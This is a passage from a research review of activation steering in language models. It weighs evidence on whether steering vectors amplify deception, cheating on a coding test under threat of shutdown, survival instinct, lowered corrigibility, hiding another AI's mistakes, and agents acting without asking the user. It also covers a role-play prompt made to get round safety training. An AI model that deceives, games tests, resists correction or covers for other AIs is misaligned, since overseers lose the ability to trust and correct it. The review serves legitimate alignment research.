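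However, steering did little that a prompt couldn't do. When Luikham told the model to fabricate, it scored 92.8 without any steering, higher than with either vector. For omission, the instruction alone scored 80.2, about the same as steering an honest model. So at least in this 70-billion-parameter model, an ordinary prompt can still elicit deception despite the model's training. In the fifty-behaviour study, misaligned traits stood out when steering was compared with prompting, but that comparison would probably come out differently here.

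Luikham also compared the vectors with random ones, which few of these studies do. In the incentive scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated, subtracting one fabrication vector made 97 per cent of the answers honest, and subtracting the other made 86 per cent honest (matching 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios). The direction of the vector clearly matters, but disturbing the model with random vectors of the same strength also made 35 per cent of the answers honest.

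The scores are reasonably reliable. Luikham labelled 120 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 85 per cent for fabrication and 82 per cent for omission. In some of the disagreements, the judge had marked an answer as an omission for leaving out details the user didn't need. This probably inflates the omission scores, so the fabrication scores are a better guide.

Luikham's stronger fabrication vector came from comparing prompts that ordered the model to deceive with prompts that ordered it to be honest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) built its lying vector from a similar contrast, and the vector separated all 200 pairs of instructions. A vector like this may work much like a hidden instruction to lie. That makes little difference for misuse, since the reader gets a false answer either way. But it weakens the case that steering amplifies the model's own disposition to deceive. The vectors from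 uninstructed deception are better evidence on that point, and they were much weaker at producing fabrication.

### When a deception vector detects but doesn't steer

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried something similar on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, and failed. Nyoma chose facts that the model recalled correctly from memory when asked plainly, and made the vector by subtracting its activations on honest answers from its activations on lies. The vector was very good for detecting lies, and a classifier trained on one family of models could usually pick out lies in another.

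Steering with the vector didn't make the model tell believable lies. Nyoma first counted a success whenever the steered answer no longer contained the correct word, and by that rule steering worked on all eight test facts. But the steered model gave "Harmony" where the answer was Mercury, and "Snowfall" where it was Everest. When Nyoma required a specific, plausible false answer, steering worked on none of the eight. Weaker steering made the model say it wasn't sure. Subtracting the vector from a lying model didn't restore the truth in any of the eight cases.

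Nyoma's experiment used only eight facts, so steering could have a true success rate of about 30 per cent and still fail on all of them about one time in twenty. Nyoma also got the lies by asking the model to play along with a fiction game, so the vector may have captured fiction more than deceit, which would explain "Snowfall". But a second vector, from a bluffing game, did no better. Model size is the most likely reason Luikham succeeded where Nyoma failed, though Luikham's model could also read the fact in its prompt instead of having to recall it.

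Either way, the drop from eight to none is a reason to read deception scores cautiously. A judge that checks only whether an answer is false would give "Snowfall" the highest score. Bas and Novak's steered answers had lost about half their coherence, so some of those that appeared deceptive may have been like "Snowfall".

Luikham's results also suggest that where a model's deception is easiest to detect doesn't predict where it is easiest to change. Classifiers for uninstructed deception scored 0.93 on activations from the model's answer, but only 0.53 on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the answer began. Guessing would score 0.5. Yet vectors taken from the end of the prompt steered better than vectors taken from the answer.

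A 2026 post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, reports a similar gap for cheating. The researcher told Gemma 2 2B that it had failed a coding test seven times and would face shutdown if it failed again. It could try honestly or use a forbidden shortcut that faked a pass. Without steering, it cheated in 26 per cent of 50 runs. A vector for calm and confidence raised that to 44 per cent, and the reverse vector lowered it to 4 per cent. The researcher also trained a classifier to predict cheating from the model's activations while it answered, but subtracting the direction the classifier had learned hardly changed the cheating rate. The average effect was about zero when one model judged the answers and a fall of nine points when another did, mostly from a single case.

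The post is weak evidence because it covers one very small model, the two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post. Its results also show that a vector's effect may not carry over to a new situation. The calm and confident vector increased cheating in the first scenario, but reduced it from 46 per cent to 8 per cent when the shortcut was to copy a saved solution.

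Other experiments have steered something close to deception but measured it loosely. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) gave a model a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive whenever the model didn't reveal it. The researchers collected 112 features that each flipped the result when strengthened or weakened. But a model that keeps a secret isn't necessarily trying to make anyone believe something false. The researchers also kept only the features that flipped an answer, so the collection can't show how often such steering works.

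Small games give a better measure of deception than a judge's opinion of whether an answer sounds deceptive, because the rules determine whether the model has deceived its partner. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), a model guides an explorer through a maze, or advises an investor while earning more commission on one of the options. The study steers the model towards honesty, but the same games would suit a test of whether steering can amplify deception.

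### Power-seeking on questionnaires

Steering studies have no standard test of power-seeking, so most of the evidence comes from related traits. Two traits in Pham and colleagues' table bear on it directly. Steering raised survival instinct from 0.67 to 0.80 and lowered corrigibility from 0.44 to 0.09. An ordinary vector lowered corrigibility to 0.19. Tan and colleagues also found that corrigibility is among the most steerable behaviours. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that steering can change how a model answers questions about shutdown and correction.

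But it is hard to know what those answers mean. Even without steering, Gemma 2 9B gave the survival-seeking answer an average probability of 0.67, and few people would conclude from this that the ordinary model resists being switched off. The steered figure of 0.80 is not much better evidence of how the model would act.

Darm and Riccardi (2025), in *Head-Specific Intervention Can Induce Misaligned AI Coordination in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a questionnaire effect remains when the model answers in its own words. They studied coordination between AIs, asking, for example, whether the model would hide another AI's mistakes to protect them both. Panickssery and colleagues had failed to steer Llama 2 reliably on this trait. Darm and Riccardi compared an ordinary steering vector, fine-tuning and their own method, which steers only a few attention heads (the parts of a layer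 that carry information between tokens). GPT-4.5 scored the free-text answers from 0 to 10, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with human raters' scores on 28 examples.

| Llama 2 7B Chat | No steering | Ordinary vector | Selected heads | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: picks coordination | 18% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Free text: score out of 10 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 3.65 | 2.85 |

The ordinary vector more than quadrupled the share of coordinating choices in the multiple-choice test but had almost no effect on the model's open-ended answers. On the question about hiding mistakes, the model with the ordinary vector chose "Yes" when given options, adding that it would do so responsibly and ethically, but declined to hide anything when given no options. The multiple-choice test alone would have made this trait look highly steerable.

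Steering selected heads did carry over to free text, but how far depended on the model. The score reached 7.46 in Mistral's Ministral 8B and 5.73 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 1.82 to only 3.54, and steering a whole layer, which is closer to what Bas and Novak did, brought it to 2.26. So the model in which Bas and Novak found power-seeking easy to amplify was the hardest of these three newer models to steer towards coordination. However, power-seeking and coordination are different traits, and Bas and Novak used a different judge and scale.

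Darm and Riccardi also tried a role-play prompt designed to get round the models' safety training, to test whether steering could block it. Without steering, that prompt got a coordination score of 4.80 from Llama 2, more than their best steering had managed. In Ministral and Phi, the prompt scored 3.77 and 2.85, and steering did considerably better. Steering therefore added a good deal to what a clever prompt could do in some models, but not in all of them.

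Even a high score in free text measures only what a model says it would do. A model that writes three paragraphs in favour of hiding another AI's mistakes has stated a position, as has one that picks option A, but at greater length. Testing whether it would hide a mistake it came across requires a model that can act.

### A steered agent with tools

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent that could ask the user a question, search the web, run code, or read and write files. The researchers counted its actions under steering vectors for several traits.

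| Vector | Asks the user | Searches the web | Runs code | Reads or writes files | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 111 |
| Tool use | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% | 213 |
| Deference | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% | 87 |

The autonomy vector changed the agent's behavior. Without steering, the agent mostly asked questions and never ran code. With the vector, it almost stopped asking questions, and about half of its actions were running code. The researchers could measure this change by counting actions, without judging whether the agent's answers sounded autonomous.

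However, every vector mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference, whichever trait the researchers had built it for. Steering an agent towards deference should presumably make it ask the user more often, but the share of its actions that were questions fell from 78 to 16 per cent. The researchers concluded that they had found a single tendency to act rather than separate traits. A power-seeking vector that behaved the same way might make an agent more active in general without giving it any particular goal, and a test that counted unrequested actions would wrongly register this as power-seeking.

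An agent that runs code without asking isn't necessarily seeking power, since it may be doing what the user wanted. The counts don't show whether it tried to gain access, resources or protection from correction that the task didn't call for. So there is decent evidence that steering can change what an agent does, but this experiment doesn't show that it can make an agent seek power.

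## Why would a character trait be easy to amplify?

Some behaviours respond to steering far better than others, even though the misaligned ones don't stand out as clearly as Bas and Novak suggested. At least five explanations are plausible. Most of them are compatible with one another, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model represents the trait as one consistent direction | Traits steer best when all their examples differ in the same way |
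| The direction feeds straight into word choice | Traits steer best when they favour particular words |
| The vector selects a character that the model learned from human writing | Related traits rise together, and familiar characters steer best |
| Safety training blocks the request but leaves the representation in place | Steering beats prompting mainly on traits that training discouraged |
| Judges score tone, which a constant push supplies at every word | Trait scores rise more than the content of the answers changes |

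### One consistent direction

A steering vector is an average of the activation differences between pairs of texts, so it works best when those differences point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is nearly as long as either and points in nearly the same direction. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their larger parts cancel, so their average is only (1, 0), which is much shorter than either and points in a very different direction.

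In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering works better when the example pairs used to make a vector agree in direction. Braun's thesis extended the analysis. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For each set, they made a vector from 250 pairs of examples and measured how far it shifted the model's preferences on 500 other questions. They measured agreement as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For behaviours with higher agreement, the model's preferences shifted further, and they shifted the wrong way on fewer questions.

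The thesis also shows how much the examples cancel out when averaged. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the least steerable, more than four times as long. If all the differences in a set had the same length, their cosine similarity to the average would be about 0.5 on average for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences don't closely follow a single direction.

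The other predictor is how cleanly the vector separates activations with the trait from activations without it. Braun places every example on the line that runs through the two averages, and computes:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the trait, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations, or how widely each group spreads. The two groups hardly overlapped for the most steerable behaviours. They overlapped considerably for the least steerable ones, so any single shift would leave a substantial share of those examples in the wrong place.

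### Why the size of the gap predicted nothing

Bas and Novak also compared examples with and without each trait, but found a correlation of only −0.045 between the size of the difference and the trait score under steering. One reason is that they measured only the gap between the two averages, which is the numerator of d′. If the gap is 2, d′ is 5 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.4, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 2. They also used the steered score as their outcome rather than the change, which Braun measured, so a trait that stayed at 60 would count as a better result than one that rose from 5 to 50.

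Still, in Braun's data the more steerable behaviours had less cancellation and therefore longer vectors, which means larger gaps between the averages. One might therefore have expected the size of the gap to help predict how steerable a behaviour is.

The difference may come from the prompts. Bas and Novak made their vectors from prompts designed to bring out a trait or its opposite. When Braun used instructions to do this, a vector made from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector made from all 500 for most behaviours, so the examples agreed closely in nearly every case. If the same happened in the fifty-behaviour study, differences in agreement would have been too small to predict much, and the size of the gap may have reflected how forcefully each prompt was worded.

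The instructions made the examples agree more but didn't improve steering, which is evidence against the idea that agreement makes steering work. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlations, and suggests that agreement and good steering may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Instructions could then increase agreement for an unrelated reason, such as a shared response to being told what to do.

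Braun also found that vectors made from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, even though some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour than on how the researcher elicits it. However, Braun used the same underlying questions throughout, so the way those questions were written could explain the result instead of the behaviour itself.

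### A direct route to word choice

A vector might also work well because it points towards the words that express a trait. After the last layer, a model rescales its internal state to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, W, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. If C stands for this whole step and r(h) for the size of the state h, then:

C(h) = Wh / r(h)

Adding a steering vector d gives:

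C(h + d) = Wh / r(h + d) + Wd / r(h + d)

If d is small compared with h, then r(h + d) is close to r(h), and the first term is roughly C(h). The second term ranks words in the same order as C(d), although its scale may differ. Ignoring that difference in scale:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

So the vector has its own list of word scores, which are added to the model's. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, and scores London at 3 and Paris at 1, giving Paris a probability of 12 per cent. If the vector's scores are −1 for London and 4 for Paris, the totals are 2 and 5, and the probability of Paris rises to 95 per cent. Billa (2026) did something similar with Gemma 2 2B in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. With a vector from London towards Paris, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

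Billa used this idea to predict which concepts can be steered. The measure, linear accessibility, applies C directly to the state at an earlier layer and counts how often the right word already ranks first. Billa tested 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, and compared each pair's highest accessibility at any layer with the largest change that steering made to the target word's probability. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models.

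Billa also trained a small neural network to recover the right word from the same activations, which gives three possible situations:

- If the network can't recover the word, the model hasn't represented the concept at that layer, and no steering method will work there.
- If the network can recover the word but C can't, the concept is present in a form that a difference of averages doesn't reach.
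- If C can recover the word, ordinary steering works.

Geography questions in Gemma were mostly in the middle situation. At each method's best layer, the network recovered every answer, but C recovered 28 per cent of them.

The high correlations depend partly on concepts that had no accessibility and didn't move at all. When Billa left out concepts with little accessibility, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or above on the other three. The correlation was also high only among closely matched concepts. Across tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, it was only 0.18, which could easily be chance, and character traits differ from one another much more than those tasks do.

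It is doubtful that the measure applies to traits. C requires a single correct word, and a deceptive answer has none. Accessibility was also zero through the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers, including in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak used. They steered it about halfway through its layers, where Billa's measure predicts no effect, and still changed many traits. Trait vectors probably work through the later layers, which the approximation leaves out. For refusal, which is closer to a trait, Billa relied on how well the activations separated instead of linear accessibility. This separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering across layers.

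Billa's results help explain why a vector can detect a trait without producing it, as with Nyoma's deception vector. A trained classifier could sort Gemma's activations with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Each token's activations contain over two thousand numbers, so a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups, whether or not that direction affects the model's output.

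### Characters learned from human writing

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Representing a speaker as a con artist helps the model predict what that speaker will say. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The persona selection model is a hypothesis that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. If so, a deception vector might move the model towards a deceitful character that it learned to write in pretraining.

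In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and averaged the activations for each role. Although the models represent each token with thousands of numbers, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles. The main direction ran from roles like the Assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to fantastical ones, such as bard and ghost. The directions were nearly identical in a version of Gemma without assistant training. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. If a few directions account for most of the differences between characters, a single vector could change many traits at once.

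These characters form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) made vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose intermediate versions are public. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Evil, which the researchers describe as shallow and ubiquitous online, reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. This fits the prediction that familiar characters are easier to steer towards, but four traits are too few to test it properly, and the researchers didn't measure how often each appeared in the training data.

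A stronger test used vectors for general characters, made without examples of the trait to be changed. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used Lu and colleagues' vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate to reduce sycophancy. They compared these with a vector made specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 labelled questions. On average, the character vectors had 68 per cent of its effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98 per cent in Qwen 3 32B.

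The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma they pointed very slightly towards sycophancy, yet they reduced it. So they can't have worked simply by reversing the sycophancy vector, which is evidence against the idea that a trait corresponds to just one direction.

The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen one. Random vectors of the same strength hardly changed Gemma's sycophancy but reduced Qwen's considerably, so some of the effect in Qwen may have come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Kelkar and colleagues also tested two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian. Steering towards them reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen only steering away from them did, so a character's name doesn't reliably predict what its vector will do.

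Steering towards conformist roles, such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator, did not reliably increase sycophancy either. This matters because misuse would involve increasing a bad trait. Qwen had little room for an increase because it already gave the sycophantic answer 84 per cent of the time, but Gemma had more room, at 60 per cent. The study is good evidence that a general character can suppress a bad trait, but not that it can amplify one.

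*Steering at the Source* found signs that different traits rely on some of the same model components. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the same three attention heads in a single layer contributed heavily to all six traits studied, including evil, hallucination, humour and passion. When the researchers disabled these heads and a few others in Qwen, the model became much worse at showing traits on request, but its knowledge scores and coherence held steady. Disabling random heads didn't have this effect.

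The shared heads don't fully explain the harmful traits. In Llama, steering only these heads amplified helplessness more than steering the whole residual stream did. For hallucination, however, steering the heads reached a score of only 38.5 while the answers remained coherent, compared with 56.3 for the best point in the residual stream. Amplifying harmful traits through the heads also sometimes did more damage to knowledge and instruction-following. The researchers concluded that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts" and depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning.

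### Safety training that blocks the request

Training might make a trait hard to elicit by prompting without making it hard to steer. A chat model learns not to be cruel when a user asks it to be, but it still has to represent cruelty, if only to recognise it in what people write. Deception would then look easy to steer mainly in comparison with how hard it is to elicit by prompting.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from long before any safety training still worked on the finished model, which is evidence that the representation survives safety training. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could identify emotions equally well from the activations of models with and without assistant training.

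However, safety training also weakened steering. In OLMo, the evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect after preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe later training as tuning the "volume" of a persona that pretraining has already set. If that training weakens the effects of both steering and prompting, steering may not have a large advantage over prompting.

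The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), which steered thirteen models from three families while they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries. Toxicity, which safety training had suppressed, appeared only when the steering was strong enough to wreck the text, often reducing it to repeated abusive words. In the smallest Llama model, steering at the highest strength the paper compared with prompting moved average sentiment from nearly neutral (−0.08) to strongly positive (0.79). At the same strength, a toxicity vector raised toxicity only from 0.00 to 0.10 and still damaged the text.

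Steering and prompting together produced toxic text without a complete loss of quality. In one of the Llama models, moderate steering sharply increased toxicity only when the model was also prompted to be toxic. So the training was more effective against either method alone than against both together.

Toxicity was the hardest of the four traits to amplify. It should have been one of the easiest if safety training only blocked requests and left steering unaffected. The task may partly explain the result, because a news summary offers little occasion for abuse, whereas Bas and Novak chose questions likely to bring out each trait. But it is still a good reason not to assume that steering easily brings back whatever training has suppressed.

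### Tone at every word

A steering vector usually pushes the model in the same way at every word. This works well for changing tone, since an answer can be boastful or sneering in every sentence, but poorly for a rule that applies only at certain positions. If a judge model scores narcissism or deception largely by tone, it could give high scores even when the substance of the answers barely changes.

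One of Kelkar and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. A user took the part of John Locke and argued that knowledge comes from experience. Gemma flattered the user and agreed when unsteered, but wrote "I must respectfully disagree" when steered with the Skeptic vector. Yet when it had to choose between two answers to the same question, it chose the same one with and without the vector.

But tone can't be the whole explanation. The model in Luikham's experiment contradicted facts it had just read, which is a change in content. Darm and Riccardi's ordinary vector moved the model's multiple-choice answers, which are single letters with no tone, much more than its free text. And a pirate's way of talking is almost purely a matter of tone, yet personas such as pirates did much worse with steering than with prompting in the fifty-behaviour study.

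A trait's starting level also affects how easily it can be amplified. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, steering had little effect on how concise or diplomatic answers to exam questions were, apparently because they were already both. Humour, which is as much a matter of tone as diplomacy, started low and had room to increase.

Hallucination may be easy to amplify for a simpler reason, which is that strong steering can disrupt the model. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found that strong steering for other properties also made models invent facts. When they steered towards positive sentiment, some summaries included happy events that weren't in the source, and steering towards negative sentiment added invented misfortunes. A vector meant to produce hallucination could therefore raise the hallucination score partly through this disruption, without acting on any specific representation of hallucination.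 Bas and Novak could have checked for this by scoring hallucination under random vectors and under vectors for harmless traits.

### What steering shows about drives

Bas and Novak suggest that misalignment behaviours may be "primitive" drives in the model's "optimization landscape". Their experiment doesn't support this. An optimisation landscape describes how a model's training error changes as its parameters change, and steering doesn't change the parameters. They also didn't examine what training had rewarded, or what the model would try to achieve without a steering vector.

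When steering towards a trait works, it shows that something in the model's activations corresponds to the trait, at least roughly, and affects what the model writes, but not that the model wants anything. Steering also works in cases where it would be odd to infer a drive. Billa's vector made Gemma place Big Ben in Paris, and Bas and Novak found that double spacing was easy to steer.

Evidence of a drive would have to come from how the model behaves without a steering vector. An unsteered agent could reasonably be said to have a drive if it kept acquiring access that its tasks didn't require, did so across very different tasks, and found another way when blocked. Steerability is a poor guide to what a model will do unsteered, because such a drive might be hard to steer if it depended on planning over many steps, while a trait that the model never shows unprompted might be easy to steer.

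### Telling the explanations apart

Calculating agreement and d′ for all fifty behaviours takes little compute. If a consistent direction makes a trait easy to amplify, both measures should predict how far each trait moves, and hallucination and power-seeking should rank near the top. Researchers would need to use the same kind of prompt to make every vector, because Braun found that instructions can raise agreement without improving steering.

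To test whether a steering vector amplifies a trait by changing word choice, researchers could remove the part of the vector that directly changes the word scores and steer with the rest. If the trait score barely falls, the vector must be working through the later layers.

If the character explanation is right, a vector made from a con artist's answers to ordinary questions should increase deception, and a deception vector should also bring out other habits of deceitful characters, such as flattery or arrogance. If the deception vector increased only deception, it would more likely represent something narrower than a character.

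To test the role of safety training, researchers would need to prompt and steer the same model before and after that training. If the training blocks only the request, trait scores should fall much more under prompting than under steering. The method in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) would allow a more demanding test, because it is meant to make a persona difficult to elicit even with an explicit prompt. If a steering vector could still bring the persona back, the training would have blocked the request but left the representation usable. If the vector also failed, the training would have done more than block the request.

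Tone is the easiest explanation to test. Another model could rewrite each steered answer in a neutral style while keeping every claim, and the judge could score the rewrite. A boastful answer would probably lose most of its score, but an answer that cites an invented court case would still cite it. Researchers could run this test on steered answers they have already collected.

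## Why do syntactic constraints resist steering?

To follow a rule such as "start every sentence with a vowel", a model must recognise where a sentence begins and behave differently there than everywhere else. Ordinary steering is badly suited to this because it adds the same vector at every word. Bas and Novak argue that such a rule often fails under steering because it requires syntactic planning, but the little planning it needs is the easier part. A writer can begin a sentence with "It" or "After" and follow it with almost anything.

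### One push at 75 words

Suppose an answer has five sentences of 15 words each. The rule applies to five words, and the other 70 should stay as they were. Suppose also that steering changes every word's chance of starting with a vowel by the same amount in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a vowel divided by the probability of anything else, and a push of 2 in log-odds multiplies them by e², or about 7.4. If 30 per cent of words would normally start with a vowel, and each word is independent of the others, the results are:

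| Push in log-odds | Chance that a word starts with a vowel | Chance that all five sentences comply | Words starting with a vowel among the other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.2% | 21 |
| 2 | 76% | 25% | 53 |
| 4.7 | 98% | 90% | 69 |

A push strong enough to make the model follow the rule reliably also makes nearly all the other words start with a vowel, and hardly any readable English is like that. If the same push of 4.7 acted only on the first word of each sentence, all five sentences would still comply 90 per cent of the time, and the other 70 words would be unaffected. Anyone running the model could program steering to work this way. The difficulty therefore comes from adding the vector everywhere, and doesn't show that the model can't follow the rule.

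The middle row also shows how much the measured success of steering depends on scoring. With a push of 2, nearly four of the five sentences comply on average, but the whole answer passes only a quarter of the time. A judge that rates deception from 0 to 100 can give a partly deceptive answer 60, whereas a strict check fails an answer that breaks the rule once. Formatting rules may therefore look harder to steer than character traits partly because researchers often score them more strictly.

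Real steering is less crude than this example. The vector is the same at every word, but the later layers combine it with everything else the model represents, including whether a sentence has just ended. A vector could in principle work like a written instruction that the model applies only where it is relevant. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from vectors that researchers made from written instructions.

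### Vectors made from formatting instructions

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same requests with and without a formatting instruction. For example, they paired "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with a version that also asked for JSON, a structured data format. The average difference in activations gave them a vector for the instruction. They then steered four small models that had received only the plain request. A program checked whether each answer followed the rule, so the results don't depend on a model's grading.

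The researchers varied how much of the vector they added at each token. They measured how far the model's state already lay along the vector's direction, then added only enough to bring it to the average for prompts containing the instruction. If that average was 10, they added 6 to a state at 4 and 1 to a state at 9. This reduces the risk of pushing too hard where the model is already following the rule.

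Without steering, about 10 per cent of answers followed the rule by accident, for example by containing no commas. Steering raised this to about 30 per cent. Writing the instruction in the prompt instead raised it to between 60 and 90 per cent. Adding steering to the prompted instruction improved results noticeably further in two of the four models.

Results varied widely between rules, which the averages don't show. Steering considerably improved compliance with the rules for all-lowercase text and highlighting. For rules about letter case, steering alone beat the written instruction in two of the models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma 2. Steering also worked for capital letters, although in the fifty-behaviour study it often scored below the prompting baseline on them.

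The studies may disagree because they added the vector at different layers. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and suspected that syntax might respond better at lower layers. Stolfo and colleagues searched for the best layer for each rule, and for capital letters they chose layer 28 in three models and layer 11 in the fourth. The choice of layer may well explain Bas and Novak's poor result, although the best layer for capital letters was usually higher than they suspected. The disagreement may also come from the models, since the two studies had none in common.

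The rule that failed most clearly required the answer to end with a particular sentence, which changed from one request to the next. One answer had to end with "Hope you agree with me", and another with a question about whether the user needed anything else. When the prompt didn't include the instruction, Stolfo and colleagues found no layer in any of the four models where steering helped. Their explanation is that the vector averages over the different endings, so it can't contain the one a particular request calls for. This failure has little to do with planning, since even a model that planned perfectly couldn't produce a sentence it hadn't been given.

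When the required sentence was in the prompt, steering helped on the validation examples in three of the four models. The vector then only had to make the model more likely to follow the instruction, not supply the wording. Each rule had only eight validation examples, so these comparisons are better evidence of a pattern than of the size of any effect.

Another rule required a title in double angle brackets. Without the instruction, only the larger Gemma 2 model had a layer where steering was useful. In some of the failures, the model wrote the opening bracket over and over. The vowel example would lead us to expect this, since a title needs brackets in two places and a constant push makes them more likely everywhere.

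Steering can still work for a rule tied to position. Wrapping an entire answer in quotation marks also requires the right symbol at the beginning and end, yet steering improved on the unsteered validation score in three of the four models. A constant push was probably enough because the vector only had to make the model open the quotation, and the model had already learned from quoted text in its training data to close it.

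### Words to include, words to avoid and numbers of sentences

A vector can also fail because it contains the wrong information. Stolfo and colleagues made vectors from instructions not to use a particular word, then checked which words each vector promoted in the model's output. Many promoted the forbidden word, so adding them makes the model more likely to use it. The vector for avoiding "fish" promoted "fish" and "marine", and the one for avoiding "Europe" promoted "European".

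This didn't happen with every word. The vector for avoiding "adult" favoured "youth" and "child". But overall, subtracting a vector made from instructions to include a word worked better, and the unwanted word appeared much less often. Avoiding a word requires no planning and applies equally throughout an answer, so neither planning nor position explains why the first vectors failed. The difference between the prompts seems to have captured the topic of the instruction better than the word "not". Since a better vector fixed the problem, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a behaviour can't be steered.

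Their vector for brevity shortened one film plot from 324 words to 23 as the steering coefficient increased, and intermediate strengths gave intermediate lengths. The researchers also asked in the prompt for an exact number of sentences, from one to five, and added a vector made from the same kind of instruction. This improved compliance significantly for four of the five numbers. But because the prompt already gave the number, the experiment doesn't show that a vector alone can make a model stop after exactly four sentences.

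An answer can pass an automatic formatting check while its content gets worse. Stolfo and colleagues found that the usual check for sections accepts empty ones. Their capital-letter vector also made one answer repeat the same few sentences. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar problem when steering a model between conflicting formatting instructions from the system prompt and the user. Adding or subtracting one direction changed which instruction the model followed, but strong steering produced an answer that passed the check with a distorted meaning.

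### Does abstraction make a target easier?

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a much wider range of targets, using 150 concepts split evenly across three levels of abstraction. The low level covered wording and format, such as emojis or uppercase text. The middle level covered ways of responding, such as sarcasm or asking a clarifying question. The high level covered personas, topics and the overall framing of an answer.

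The researchers steered three small models on 50 prompts at many different strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. A judge model labelled each answer a success if it showed the concept and still answered the question, and otherwise labelled the steering too weak or too strong. Its labels agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). They left out prompt-concept pairs that already succeeded without steering.

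With ordinary difference-of-averages vectors, the success rates were:

| Model | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |

All the rates are low, apparently because they include answers from every steering strength, and many strengths were far too weak or too strong. But in every model, steering succeeded about half as often for low-level concepts as for the others, and the order was the same with vectors taken from trained classifiers. Fan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors capture surface features of text less well than abstract, meaningful concepts.

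This supports Bas and Novak's observation that formatting is often harder to steer than disposition, but not their explanation. The low level includes very different kinds of constraint. By a rough count of the published list, about a dozen of its 50 concepts could apply throughout an answer, including lowercase text, Japanese and frequent exclamation marks. Nine set how the answer begins or ends, and four require an exact number of sentences or bullet points. Others require a JSON object, a rhyme scheme or a poetic metre. An average over them can't show whether abstraction, position or counting causes the difficulty.

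Fan and colleagues deliberately included hard examples, such as a requirement for exactly three bullet points, which they say seems impossible to steer. They don't report a separate score for it. They could test the alternative explanations without steering a model again by sorting their existing answers by whether the target is constant, positional or numerical. A constant target should have a wide range of steering strengths that work. The range should be narrow or empty for a rule about the first word of each sentence, because a strength that works at the beginning of a sentence would damage the middle.

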